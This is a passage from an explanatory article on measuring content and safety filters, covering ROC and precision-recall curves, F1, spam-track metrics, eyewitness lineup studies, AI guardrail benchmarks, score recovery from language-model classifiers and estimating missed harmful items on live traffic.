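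For filters A and B, the edge rises from the bottom left corner to filter A's best setting without false positives, where the true positive rate is 40%. It then runs straight to filter B's setting with a 20% false positive rate and a 100% true positive rate, and continues along the top.

A random mixture of the two settings gives a point in the middle of that sloping stretch, which no threshold on either filter can do. For each message, the operator flips a coin and uses filter A's decision on heads and filter B's on tails. The expected false positive rate is halfway between 0% and 20%, and the expected detection rate is halfway between 40% and 100%, so the mixture flags 10% of harmless messages and 70% of harmful ones. With a false positive limit of 10%, filter A alone would catch 40% of harmful messages and filter B alone would catch none. A weighted coin gives any other point on the line.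 For example, if it picks filter B a quarter of the time, the expected false positive rate is 5% and the expected detection rate is 55%.

The same coin-flip method works with two thresholds on one filter whose ROC curve has a dent. However, the same message can pass one time and be blocked the next, so someone trying to get a harmful message through can keep sending it until it passes. Deriving the coin flip from the text of the message would prevent this for exact repeats but not for reworded versions.

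The slope of the edge connects the graph to costs. Going from filter A's setting to filter B's gains 60 percentage points of detection for 20 points of false positives, a slope of 3. The slope at which an operator should be indifferent is

(cost of a false positive × number of harmless items) / (cost of a miss × number of harmful items).

In an example from Provost and Fawcett, harmless items outnumber harmful ones by five to one. If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, the ratio of harmless to harmful items, weighted by how bad each error is, is 5, and filter A's setting is better. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false positive, the weighted ratio is 1/5, and filter B's setting is better.

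### What AUROC averages over

Filters A and B have the same AUROC, but few operators would be indifferent between them. In 2009 the statistician David Hand raised a deeper objection, that AUROC does not average over operators' needs in a consistent way.

An operator who doesn't know exactly how the costs of the two errors compare can judge a filter by calculating its loss at each plausible cost ratio, using the best threshold for that ratio, and then taking a weighted average. Hand showed that AUROC amounts to an average of this kind, but with weights that depend on how the filter's own scores are distributed. Comparing two filters by AUROC therefore assumes different beliefs about costs for each filter, even though the costs depend on the operator's situation and should not change with the filter. Hand proposed an alternative, the H-measure, which fixes the weights in advance for every filter.

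Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the inconsistency comes from assuming that the operator always picks the best threshold for the costs. If the operator instead flags some share of the items, with every share from none to all equally likely regardless of the costs, the expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises. This relationship is the same for every filter tested on the same data.

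The ten messages can be used to check this. The operator could flag the top 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all 10. Across these eleven options, filters A and B both average 6.4 correct decisions out of ten, as they must with equal AUROCs.

The reply gives AUROC a consistent meaning, but an odd one for a content filter. It assumes an operator who is as likely to flag nine-tenths of all traffic as one-tenth. Most filters flag a small share, and a filter with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at the very low false positive rates it needs. Hand's objection matters less to someone who already knows what false positive rate they will accept, because comparing filters at that rate requires no averaging over misclassification costs.

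### Precision-recall curves and the base rate

A precision-recall curve comes from the same threshold sweep as an ROC curve, but plots precision against the detection rate, or recall. With its threshold just below 0.60, filter A flags four harmful messages and one harmless one, so precision and recall are both 80%.

If the test contained 500 harmless messages instead of five, with scores spread in the same way, the filter would flag 100 of them. Recall would still be 80% and the false positive rate still 20%, so the ROC curve would not change. Precision would drop to 4 out of 104, or 3.8%, and the precision-recall curve would fall too.

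An operator can use a precision-recall curve to estimate how much of a moderator's queue will consist of mistakes, provided that the test set has the same base rate as the traffic. On a single test set, ROC and precision-recall curves rank filters the same way at a given detection rate, because fewer false positives mean higher precision. Across test sets with different base rates, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) can change even if discrimination stays the same. A filter that scores items at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate, which is about 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.001 on one where one item in a thousand is harmful. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is about 0.5 on both.

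In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested safety classifiers on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They chose AUPRC as a measure because it doesn't depend on any one threshold. On general safety topics in English, Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B had an AUPRC of 93.9 out of 100 for prompts and 92.1 for responses. On requests for content that breaks local norms or taboos, its scores were 56.7 for prompts and 67.1 for responses. Tasawong and colleagues took declines like these as evidence that the classifiers understand the region's cultures poorly.

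Some of the decline in AUPRC probably comes from the base rate, the share of items that are harmful. The general set was balanced, but many items in the cultural set were labeled "sensitive", meaning neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. The evaluation counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. This lowers the base rate for prompts and raises it for responses, which is consistent with AUPRC falling further for prompts. The cultural items may well be harder too, but AUPRC alone cannot separate the two effects.

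### F1 at a default threshold

Many evaluations of safety classifiers report F1, a single number that combines precision and recall at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. It is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a filter can't get a good score by flagging almost nothing. But F1 depends on the threshold and the base rate as well as on discrimination.

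The table uses the classifier whose scores form two bell curves with a d′ of 2. It gives F1 at three thresholds, on a balanced test and on traffic where one item in a thousand is harmful.

| Threshold | F1, balanced test | F1, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

A worse classifier can easily get a higher F1 than this one. A filter with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold halfway between its two curves gets an F1 of 0.77 on the balanced test, which is higher than the better classifier gets with its threshold at 2. The best threshold also depends on the test. The lowest of the three thresholds gives the best F1 on balanced data, while the highest gives the best F1 on the realistic traffic.

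Evaluators commonly set the threshold at 0.5, the middle of the scale. Tasawong and colleagues tested this choice by calculating F1 at a range of thresholds, using the probabilities that each model gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe" as its answer. Two of the three models tested, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, are language models fine-tuned (trained further) to classify harmful content. Their F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and declined as the threshold rose. Many harmful items must therefore have scored between 0.1 and 0.5, high enough to stand out from most safe items but too low to be flagged at the usual threshold.

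The third model, Gemma-3-it 27B, is a general-purpose model that classified the items on instruction alone. It tended to flag too much at every threshold, and its results hardly changed from one threshold to another, likely because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. Moving a threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 has little effect if few items score between those values. Tasawong and colleagues found that all three models gave extreme scores even to the sensitive items, which they had expected to score in the middle.

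Comparing F1 at a threshold of 0.5 would put the two fine-tuned models at a disadvantage, because that threshold suits them badly, while Gemma's F1 would be about the same at any threshold. In a separate error analysis, LlamaGuard-3 8B looked too lenient. When both the prompt and the response were harmful, it labelled both safe in 25% of cases. Lowering the threshold may reduce some of that leniency. On general topics in English, LlamaGuard had a higher AUPRC than Gemma for both prompts and responses, which suggests that it separated harmful from safe content better there, despite its leniency.

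The threshold of 0.1 comes from a benchmark where half the examples in the main parts are harmful. At a lower base rate, the same classifiers would reach their best F1 at a higher threshold, so 0.1 is not suitable as a new default.

### A single number for spam filters

The organisers of the 2005 spam track also wanted one number that they could calculate from a filter's decisions alone. They rejected accuracy, because it rewards thresholds that make little sense for email, where losing a legitimate message is usually much worse than receiving an unwanted one. They did not want to fix the relative importance of the two errors either. Instead, Cormack and Lynam averaged the two error rates on a logarithmic scale of odds:

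lam% = logit⁻¹( [logit(hm%) + logit(sm%)] / 2 ), where logit(x) = log( x / (100% − x) ).

Here hm% is the share of legitimate mail ("ham") that the filter blocks, which is its false positive rate, and sm% is the share of spam that it misses. The abbreviation lam% stands for logistic average misclassification percentage. In lam%, halving the odds of one error counts as much as halving the odds of the other.

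For ijsSPAM2, hm% was 0.23% and sm% was 0.95%. The odds are 0.23/99.77 = 0.00231 and 0.95/99.05 = 0.00959. Averaging their logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which gives 0.00470. This converts back to a lam% of 0.47%. A plain average of the two error rates would be 0.59%.

Cormack and Lynam called lam% threshold-neutral, but it stays constant only along curves of one shape, which arise when the scores of both groups follow logistic distributions (similar to bell curves) of equal width. It is therefore closely related to d′ and has the same weakness. Cormack reports two other points on the published curve for ijsSPAM2. The filter misses 1.78% of spam when it blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail, and 9.89% when it blocks 0.01%. lam% works out at 0.42% at the first point and 0.33% at the second. Raising the threshold would thus have improved the filter's lam%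 by almost a third without any change to its classifier.

This largely explains why bogofilter came first on lam%, with 0.30%, but only fifth on ROC area among the best filters from each organisation. Its threshold was very high, and its false positive rate was based on only about three lost messages. The filter 621SPAM3 was a more extreme case. On one volunteer's private mailbox, it blocked almost no legitimate mail but missed 66% of the spam, and its lam% of 0.95% was still the third best. If it had been set to block 0.1% of legitimate mail, it would have missed only about 6% of the spam.

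The track's organisers published lam% alongside ROC area and the share of spam missed at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so readers could see where the rankings differed.

### Cautious witnesses and police lineups

Psychologists who study eyewitnesses argued longer over the same confusion. In a police lineup, a witness looks at a suspect among several fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. The witness sees all the faces at once in a simultaneous lineup and one at a time in a sequential lineup, which in its original version stops at the first "yes".

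Early experiments found that sequential lineups led to fewer identifications of innocent suspects and only slightly fewer of guilty ones. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) reports that this evidence persuaded about 30% of US jurisdictions, as well as Canada and the United Kingdom, to adopt some form of the sequential lineup. Many of the studies used the diagnosticity ratio, the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. This ratio rises when witnesses become more cautious, even if they are no better at recognising anyone. For the two bell curves with a d′ of 2, the ratio is about 5 with the threshold at 1, 22 at 2 and 118 at 3.

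Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver operating characteristic analysis of eyewitness memory*, used ROC curves to compare simultaneous and sequential lineups in three experiments. Because researchers can't set a witness's threshold directly, they ask how confident the witness is. Counting only the most confident identifications gives the point for the most cautious threshold, and progressively adding less confident ones gives the rest of the curve. The sequential procedure appeared to be worse at separating guilty from innocent suspects, but Kaesler and colleagues list only one of the experiments as favouring simultaneous lineups.

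Gary Wells and colleagues, who had long worked with the diagnosticity ratio, objected to the use of ROC curves. Rotello and Chen (2016) answered their objections in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*. One objection was that witnesses can choose the suspect, a filler or nobody, whereas an ROC curve allows only two responses. Researchers usually group filler choices and rejections together as "suspect not identified". Rotello and Chen replied that the diagnosticity ratio combines them in the same way, so this objection is not a reason to prefer the ratio.

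A more substantial objection concerned "filler siphoning". If the fillers in a lineup resemble the culprit, a witness with a poor memory who picks someone anyway will often pick a filler. This protects an innocent suspect without improving the witness's memory. Wells and colleagues showed that counting filler picks as false identifications can reverse a result. Fair lineups, with plausible fillers, had a larger ROC area than biased ones when only picks of an innocent suspect counted, and a smaller area when picks of fillers counted too.

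Rotello and Chen answered that the second curve measures how well witnesses tell the culprit from everyone in a lineup without the culprit. That is easier when the fillers look nothing like the culprit. Courts need to know how well a procedure separates guilty from innocent suspects, and the first curve measures that. The reply is convincing as advice to the police, who know the fillers are innocent and will not charge them. It does not show that witnesses remember better, which was part of what Wells and colleagues doubted.

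Kaesler and colleagues separated the effect of a lineup's structure from the strength of witnesses' memories, because structure can change the ROC curve while memory stays the same. For example, in a simultaneous lineup of six, even a witness who always picks someone will choose an innocent suspect only about one time in six, so the curve ends at that false identification rate. To estimate memory strength, they built a signal detection model for each procedure and fitted the models to older studies, eight recent ones and a new experiment. Witnesses were more cautious in sequential lineups than in simultaneous ones, but the strength of their memories differed little or not at all.

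More recent data favour simultaneous lineups. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, analysed a laboratory study with 6,230 participants and found a d′ of 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones. In 348 real lineups in Houston, the estimates were 2.93 and 2.03, but these depend more on the model because nobody knew which suspects were guilty. In both studies, witnesses in sequential lineups saw every face, even after saying "yes" to one, and the two procedures had about the same rate of false identification. Researchers still dispute whether sequential lineups are as good as simultaneous ones or somewhat worse, but neither view supports the original claim that they improve accuracy.

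### Guardrail leaderboards

Public comparisons of AI guardrails still mostly measure each model at a single operating point. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, ran safety classifiers on 7,232 prompts from three collections. It reduced each model's answer to "safe" or "unsafe" and ranked the models by their average F1. It also plotted the share of unsafe prompts caught against the share of safe prompts allowed, with one point for each model.

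The second graph is more informative because it shows the two error rates separately. Artificial Analysis used it to advise operators to choose a more permissive or more restrictive model depending on which error would be worse for them. But a model's position on the graph partly reflects its threshold, so an operator who wanted fewer false positives might only need to raise that threshold rather than switch models.

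The average F1 also combines tests with very different base rates. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe. A filter that caught 80% of harmful prompts and flagged 5% of harmless ones on both would have an F1 of 0.65 on ToxicChat and 0.86 on XSTest.

According to Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* page, its any-guardrail software library treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same data version, labels, metric, testing software and threshold policy. The library therefore will not rank one filter's F1 at a threshold of 0.5 against another's F1 at its best threshold.

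Comparing filters at the thresholds that maximize their F1 scores prevents some misleading rankings. A shared threshold of 0.5 can be strict for one filter and permissive for another, as the results for LlamaGuard and Gemma suggest. But the filters may still have quite different false positive rates at their best F1 thresholds. An operator who can accept a false positive rate of at most 1% needs to know how much each filter catches at that rate, which F1 scores don't show.

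## Tracing the curve when scores or labels are missing

To measure what share of harmful items a filter catches at a false positive rate of 1%, a tester needs a score for every item and a correct label for enough of them. Many filters return only a verdict or offer only two or three settings. On live traffic, reviewers usually see only the items that the filter flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful items it missed.

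### Recovering a score from a verdict

Many guardrails are language models that answer in words. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every possible token. Meta's Llama Guard models give their verdict in the first token, which is either "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score.

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) used this method in *TWGuard* to test a filter they made by fine-tuning LlamaGuard-3 8B on prompts from Taiwan. The model's software returns the log-probability of the first token, and taking the exponential gives the probability p. The score is p if the token is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe". For example, "safe" with a log-probability of −0.105 means p = 0.90 and a score of 0.10, while "unsafe" with a log-probability of −0.51 gives a score of 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 reproduces the model's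 own verdicts, and a threshold of 0.05 would flag both items.

This calculation counts any probability the model gave to words other than "safe" and "unsafe" as evidence of harm. Dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of the two words avoids the problem, but only works if the software reports both probabilities.

The recovered scores help explain the differences between three versions of the Taiwanese filter. Chu and colleagues trained one version on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, and another on a balanced set that also included "augmented" prompts, which were safe prompts that a language model had rewritten to be unsafe. They trained the final version, TWGuard, on a larger set with about 7% unsafe prompts, close to the share in real conversations. The counts, d′ and c below are calculated from the published rates on 133 unsafe and 532 safe test prompts.

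| Training data | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts flagged | AUPRC | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 9 | 130 | 0.952 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Balanced, with augmented prompts | 5 | 128 | 0.950 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 7% unsafe (TWGuard) | 1 | 125 | 0.970 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The augmented prompts mainly made the filter less strict. They cut false positives almost in half, but the filter also caught two fewer unsafe prompts, and AUPRC and d′ hardly changed. TWGuard is even less strict and may also discriminate slightly better, though that advantage rests on a handful of prompts. AUPRC is comparable across these three versions because they all ran on the same test set. The original LlamaGuard-3 8B flagged 14 safe prompts and only 75 unsafe ones, so it is clear even without scores that all three versions beat it.

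Commercial services often hide token probabilities. If the service picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, a tester can send the same item several times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as a score. Three "unsafe" verdicts in ten runs give a score of 0.3. If the true probability is 0.3, the score's standard error is about 0.14 after ten runs and 0.05 after a hundred.

Repeated sampling also creates many ties. An item with a 0.1 probability of an "unsafe" verdict has a 35% chance of coming back "safe" ten times in a row, which makes it look the same as an item with a probability near zero. This would be a serious problem for LlamaGuard-3 8B, which had its best F1 at a threshold of around 0.1 in tests by Tasawong and colleagues. Repeating the request adds no information if the service always picks the most probable token, because the verdict is the same every time.

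Other filters give graded verdicts. Qwen3Guard, made by Alibaba's Qwen team, labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. Chu and colleagues tested it in strict mode, which flags controversial and unsafe content, and in loose mode, which flags only unsafe content. One set of verdicts therefore gives two operating points. Strict mode had a higher F1, but its false positive rate was 3.9%, three times that of loose mode.

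A middle grade is useful as a score only if it means "less likely to be harmful than the top grade". Of the 21 safe prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged in strict mode, 18 concerned politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Qwen3Guard's middle grade, "controversial", may therefore partly identify sensitive topics. If so, moving from loose to strict mode would change what the filter detects as well as how readily it flags prompts.

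### Models that rank better than they label

A tester who has scores can check whether a model's mistakes come from poor ranking or from a badly placed threshold. Barrios and Barrios (2026) did this in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* for 14 small open models that take both images and text. The tests paired a safe scene with a dangerous one. In one pair, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track.

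For each scene, Barrios and Barrios compared the model's probabilities for the answers "SAFE" and "UNSAFE". Qwen3.5-2B gave "UNSAFE" a probability of 8.5% for the view from above and 26.9% for the track. It ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe, because neither probability reached 50%.

On MSSBench chat, a benchmark with 600 such pairs, Qwen3.5-2B gave the dangerous scene the higher score in 88% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in 40%. This gap exaggerates the problem with the threshold, because random scores would rank half the pairs correctly but label both scenes correctly in at most a quarter. Barrios and Barrios therefore compared the ranking rate, R, with A, the share of individual scenes labelled correctly. Random guessing gives 50% on both. For Qwen3.5-2B, R was 88% and A was 69.8%.

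Some gap between R and A is normal, because picking the more dangerous of two scenes is easier than judging one scene alone. With the two bell curves and a d′ of 2, a classifier ranks 92% of random pairs correctly but labels at most 84% of a balanced set correctly. Barrios and Barrios split the gap into three parts:

R − A = (A* − A) + (AUROC − A*) + (R − AUROC).

Here A* is the accuracy at the best single threshold. The table gives the three parts, in percentage points, for the two models with the highest AUROC on the chat scenes.

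| Part of the gap | Source of the difference | Qwen3.5-2B | LFM2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* − A | A badly placed threshold | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| AUROC − A* | Overlap between safe and dangerous scores | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| R − AUROC | Correct order within pairs that does not hold across the whole set | 2.1 | 3.5 |

A better threshold can remove only the first part. Removing the second requires a better classifier, and using the third requires comparing a scene with others from the same situation.

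On MSSBench chat, 10 of the 14 models ranked scenes better than they labelled them, by a wider margin than their AUROC would predict. On the other four benchmarks with paired scenes, the counts were 4, 6, 13 and 13. The best threshold looks slightly too good when a tester chooses and measures it on the same scenes. When Barrios and Barrios chose it on half of the pairs and tested it on the other half, the threshold removed 32% to 45% of the gap for the two best models.

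The benchmark's dangerous images were usually larger than its safe ones, so a model could have ranked images well by size alone. A rule based only on image size labelled 82.3% of scenes correctly. However, when Barrios and Barrios padded all the images to the same size, the AUROCs of the two best models fell by no more than 0.013, so those models were not relying on size.

A more serious limitation is that a recovered score applies only to the prompt that produced it. The threshold part of Qwen3.5-2B's gap ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 points depending on how the safety instruction was worded, in line with the earlier evidence that system prompts affect strictness. Barrios and Barrios also asked 150 pairs of questions with no safety instruction. Qwen3.5-2B warned of some risk in 55% of its answers about dangerous scenes and 45% of those about safe scenes, and LFM2.5-VL-3B did so in about a quarter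 of both. Yet each model's scores had ranked at least 92% of these pairs correctly. Good ranking under a classification prompt is therefore weak evidence that the same model will warn users in conversation.

Barrios and Barrios also tried setting the threshold without labels, using the average score of a batch of scenes. On the chat benchmark, this recovered 77% of the threshold part for Qwen3.5-2B and 99% for LFM2.5-VL-3B. The method works best when about half the scenes are dangerous. When every scene in a batch was dangerous, a combination of the two models flagged only about half, because many scores in any batch fall below the batch's average.

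### Why temperature is a poor strictness control

Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, is not a substitute for an adjustable threshold when tracing a filter's curve. For a one-word verdict, a temperature of T raises the original odds of "unsafe" against "safe" to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 2, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.75 and a probability of 0.1 rises to 0.25.

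Suppose a filter gives every harmful item a 0.9 probability of being flagged and every harmless item a 0.1 probability. If it samples its verdicts from these probabilities, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the detection rate from 90% to 75% and raises the false positive rate from 10% to 25%. Misses and false positives both become more common, which a change in strictness alone could not cause.

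Temperature has a different effect when the model writes a longer answer and its confidence in that answer is the score. Jon-Paul Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* tested three language models on factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, in 168,000 trials. It scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

The criterion c rose with temperature, as it would if temperature controlled strictness. But AUROC also rose, by 0.071 to 0.146, in all six combinations of model and question set. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, it went from 0.62 to 0.76. Greater knowledge does not explain the increase, since one model's share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34% as temperature rose. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUROC to a wider spread of scores, which made correct and incorrect answers easier to tell apart. Temperature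 also changed the answers, so each temperature effectively produced a different test set.

In a human check, the automatic marking missed about 30% of correct answers, so the individual values of d′ and c are uncertain. The experiment also used factual questions rather than harmful content. Even so, a tester can't assume that results at several temperatures trace one ROC curve.

### Web filters at three settings

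A filter with three strictness settings gives three operating points. A tester can run the same items at each setting and score each item by the most lenient setting that blocks it. This works if each setting also blocks everything that the more lenient settings block, which the tester can check. Connecting the points with straight lines gives a rough ROC curve.

In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002), Richardson, Resnick and colleagues tested seven web filters this way, six of them common in US schools and libraries. They imitated teenagers' searches for health information and pornography, sorted the results by content, and ran each filter at two or three levels of restrictiveness. The table shows the average rates across the filters, with d′ calculated from those averages.

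| Setting | Health pages blocked | Pornography blocked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% | 3.3 |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% | 2.9 |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% | 2.0 |

The most restrictive setting blocked 17 times as many health pages as the least restrictive, but only four percentage points more pornography. Richardson and colleagues concluded that the blocking of health pages depended more on the setting than on the product.

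Blocking was worse for some searches than the averages show. Even at the least restrictive setting, the products blocked about 10% of the health pages found with some search terms related to sexuality, such as "condoms" and "gay".

The last step, from the moderate to the most restrictive setting, did no better than chance. It blocked 20% of the health pages that were still available (19 of every 95). Blocking 20% of all remaining pages at random would have raised the share of pornography blocked from 90% to 92%, and the products reached 91%. The most restrictive point therefore lies on or slightly below the convex hull, and an operator would gain nothing from using that setting to block pornography.

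The settings also differed in more than their threshold, since the least restrictive one blocked only pornography and the stricter ones added other kinds of content. This explains why d′ fell so far. In z-values, the line between the last two points has a slope of about 0.06, far below the range that Swets reported. A school that wanted to block the added categories would judge the stricter settings by how well they caught that material, which these figures do not measure.

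The same check is useful for any product with named levels. If a stricter level blocks many more harmless items and hardly any more harmful ones, it may be adding new categories or flagging items the classifier can't tell apart. Reviewers can usually tell which by examining a sample of the extra blocks, but not from the error rates alone.

### Estimating what the filter missed

Every item in a test set has a label, but on live traffic reviewers typically label only what the filter flags. They can calculate precision exactly but not the detection rate, because the items the filter missed are unlabelled among everything that passed. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias.

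The remedy is to review a random sample of the passed items as well. If reviewers check one item in 20, each harmful item they find counts as 20. It makes sense to sample more heavily just below the threshold, where harmful items are more common.

Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.5 checks a million items and flags 2,000. Reviewers check all of those and a sample of the rest.

| Score | Items | Reviewed | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful items |
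|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (flagged) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 18,000 | 900 | 27 | 20 | 540 |
| Below 0.2 | 980,000 | 1,960 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

The estimated total is 2,240 harmful items. The filter caught 1,200 of them, a detection rate of 54%, and its 800 false positives give a false positive rate of 0.08%. Based on the sample, lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch 1,740 harmful items, or 78%, and raise the false positive rate to 1.8%. These are two points on the ROC curve for live traffic, obtained without changing the threshold for users.

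The estimate depends heavily on the single harmful item in the bottom row. When one item is observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Multiplied by 500, that gives between 13 and about 2,800 missed items, and a detection rate between 27% and 68% even if the other rows are exactly right. If the sample from that row had contained no harmful items, the usual upper limit on the expected count would still be about three, or 1,500 items in the traffic.

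Reviewers' mistakes matter more here too. If they wrongly labelled one in 1,000 harmless items as harmful, about two false cases would appear in the bottom row, adding about 1,000 nonexistent misses to the total. Getting a second opinion on every item labelled harmful in the low-scoring sample is therefore worth the small extra effort.

Some operators have promised customers that no one will read their data. At Microsoft, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) tested a possible substitute for human review. A second model takes each item and the filter's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. They developed this model on labelled public data, holding out each of 13 datasets in turn to imitate unfamiliar traffic.

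The gain from using a second model to judge whether a filter's verdicts were correct varied widely. Granite Guardian, a small filter from IBM, was right about 58% of the time, averaged over the datasets, so trusting every verdict would be right equally often. The best second model, a prompted version of GPT-5.4, judged those verdicts correctly 84% of the time. For Qwen3Guard, the best gain over trusting every verdict was 11 percentage points, and the second model that achieved it beat that baseline on only 6 of the 13 datasets. Under stricter privacy rules, where the second model received only a scrambled numerical representation of the text, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.1.

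Checking whether a "safe" verdict is correct means classifying the item again, so this method replaces missing labels with another classifier's estimates. These can help pick out doubtful verdicts for closer checks. Using them to count misses is much riskier, because harmful items are rare. If the second model gave harmless items an average 1% chance of being missed harm, a million of them would add 10,000 to the estimated number of misses, even though none was harmful. Faulkner and colleagues likewise warn that systematic errors in these probabilities would bias any overall estimate.

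### Comparing two filters without counting the misses

Reviewers can compare two filters that check the same traffic without counting the harmful items that both missed. They only need to check the items that at least one filter flagged. The filter that flagged more harmful items has the higher detection rate, and the one that flagged more harmless items has the higher false positive rate, because the total numbers of harmful and harmless items are the same for both filters.

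This is especially valuable for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), where reviewing a large random sample of images that the filter passed would be slow and could expose staff to traumatic content. Platforms recognise known images by their digital fingerprints, but need a classifier to find new ones. OpenAI (2026) released such a classifier in November with a model card, a document that describes a model's training, performance and limitations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material, helped train and evaluate the classifier.

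OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images uploaded by users. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images but find roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). For every 100 images the existing tool flagged, the new classifier would flag 52, with about as many abusive images among them, so its precision would be about 1.9 times as high (100/52). This matches OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

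If the number of abusive images stayed the same, all the removed flags were mistakes, so false positives must have fallen by more than 48%. If 10 of the old tool's 100 flags were correct, false positives fell from 90 to 42, or by 53%. If 30 were correct, false positives fell from 70 to 22, or by 69%.

A higher threshold would also have reduced the number of flags, but the filter would normally have found fewer abusive images. For the two bell curves with a d′ of 2 and one harmful item in 1,000, raising the threshold from 2 until the filter flags 48% fewer items reduces the harmful items found from 500 to about 395 per million items screened. Finding roughly the same number with about half the flags is therefore good evidence of better discrimination.

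The improvement from the old tool to the new one is not conclusive evidence of a better classifier, because the old tool may have been at a poor setting. Moving the web filters in the 2002 study from their most restrictive setting to the moderate one would have unblocked four-fifths of the blocked health pages and reduced the share of pornography blocked by only one percentage point. If the old tool's lowest-scoring flags were almost all mistakes, raising its threshold might have achieved much of the same improvement. Testing both tools on the same images at a range of thresholds would show how much of the improvement came from the new classifier.

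Companies that tried the classifier early reported results that measure different things. At fal, which hosts AI models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision at a high threshold. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is a detection rate for one kind of material. At invideo AI, 25% of flagged cases led to a ban, but that figure depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier. The difference between 72% and 25% is therefore not evidence that the classifier worked better at fal.

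The overall results also hide large differences between racial groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal flagged 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. If the test images resemble those in circulation, abuse of Black children is considerably more likely to go undetected, since the signal missed about 39% of the images in that group and between 10% and 16% in the others.

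Detection rates alone do not identify the cause. The classifier might give images of Black children lower scores whether or not they show abuse. It could then still separate abusive from non-abusive images well within that group, but the shared threshold would be too high for the group. Or the classifier might be worse at recognising abuse in those images. Comparing false positive rates, or preferably whole ROC curves, for each group would help to distinguish these explanations. A lower threshold would catch more of the missed images in either case, but in the second it would also produce many more false positives.

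Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers have smaller gaps, because their developers do not publish model cards. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI's classifier also performs less well on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI had not yet tested it on video. ROOST, a nonprofit that builds safety software, is not wholly independent because it offers the classifier through its own review tool, but OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses itself.

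### Separating radiologists' skill from their thresholds

Radiology has the opposite problem. When a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia, the patient gets treatment, and nobody may ever find out whether the diagnosis was a false positive. Misses are partly visible, because a patient whose pneumonia the radiologist missed often comes back sicker.

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu used this to study chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where radiologists differed widely in how often they diagnosed pneumonia. Economists had usually attributed such differences to preference, meaning that some doctors have a lower threshold for diagnosis than others. The three economists asked how much of the difference came from skill.

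Within a hospital, the X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on duty, so over time the radiologists see similar patients. Let S be the share of patients who have pneumonia, which is then about the same for every radiologist. For one radiologist, let P be the share of patients diagnosed and m the share with pneumonia whom the radiologist missed. The share correctly diagnosed is S − m, which gives

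detection rate = (S − m) / S

false positive rate = (P − S + m) / (1 − S).

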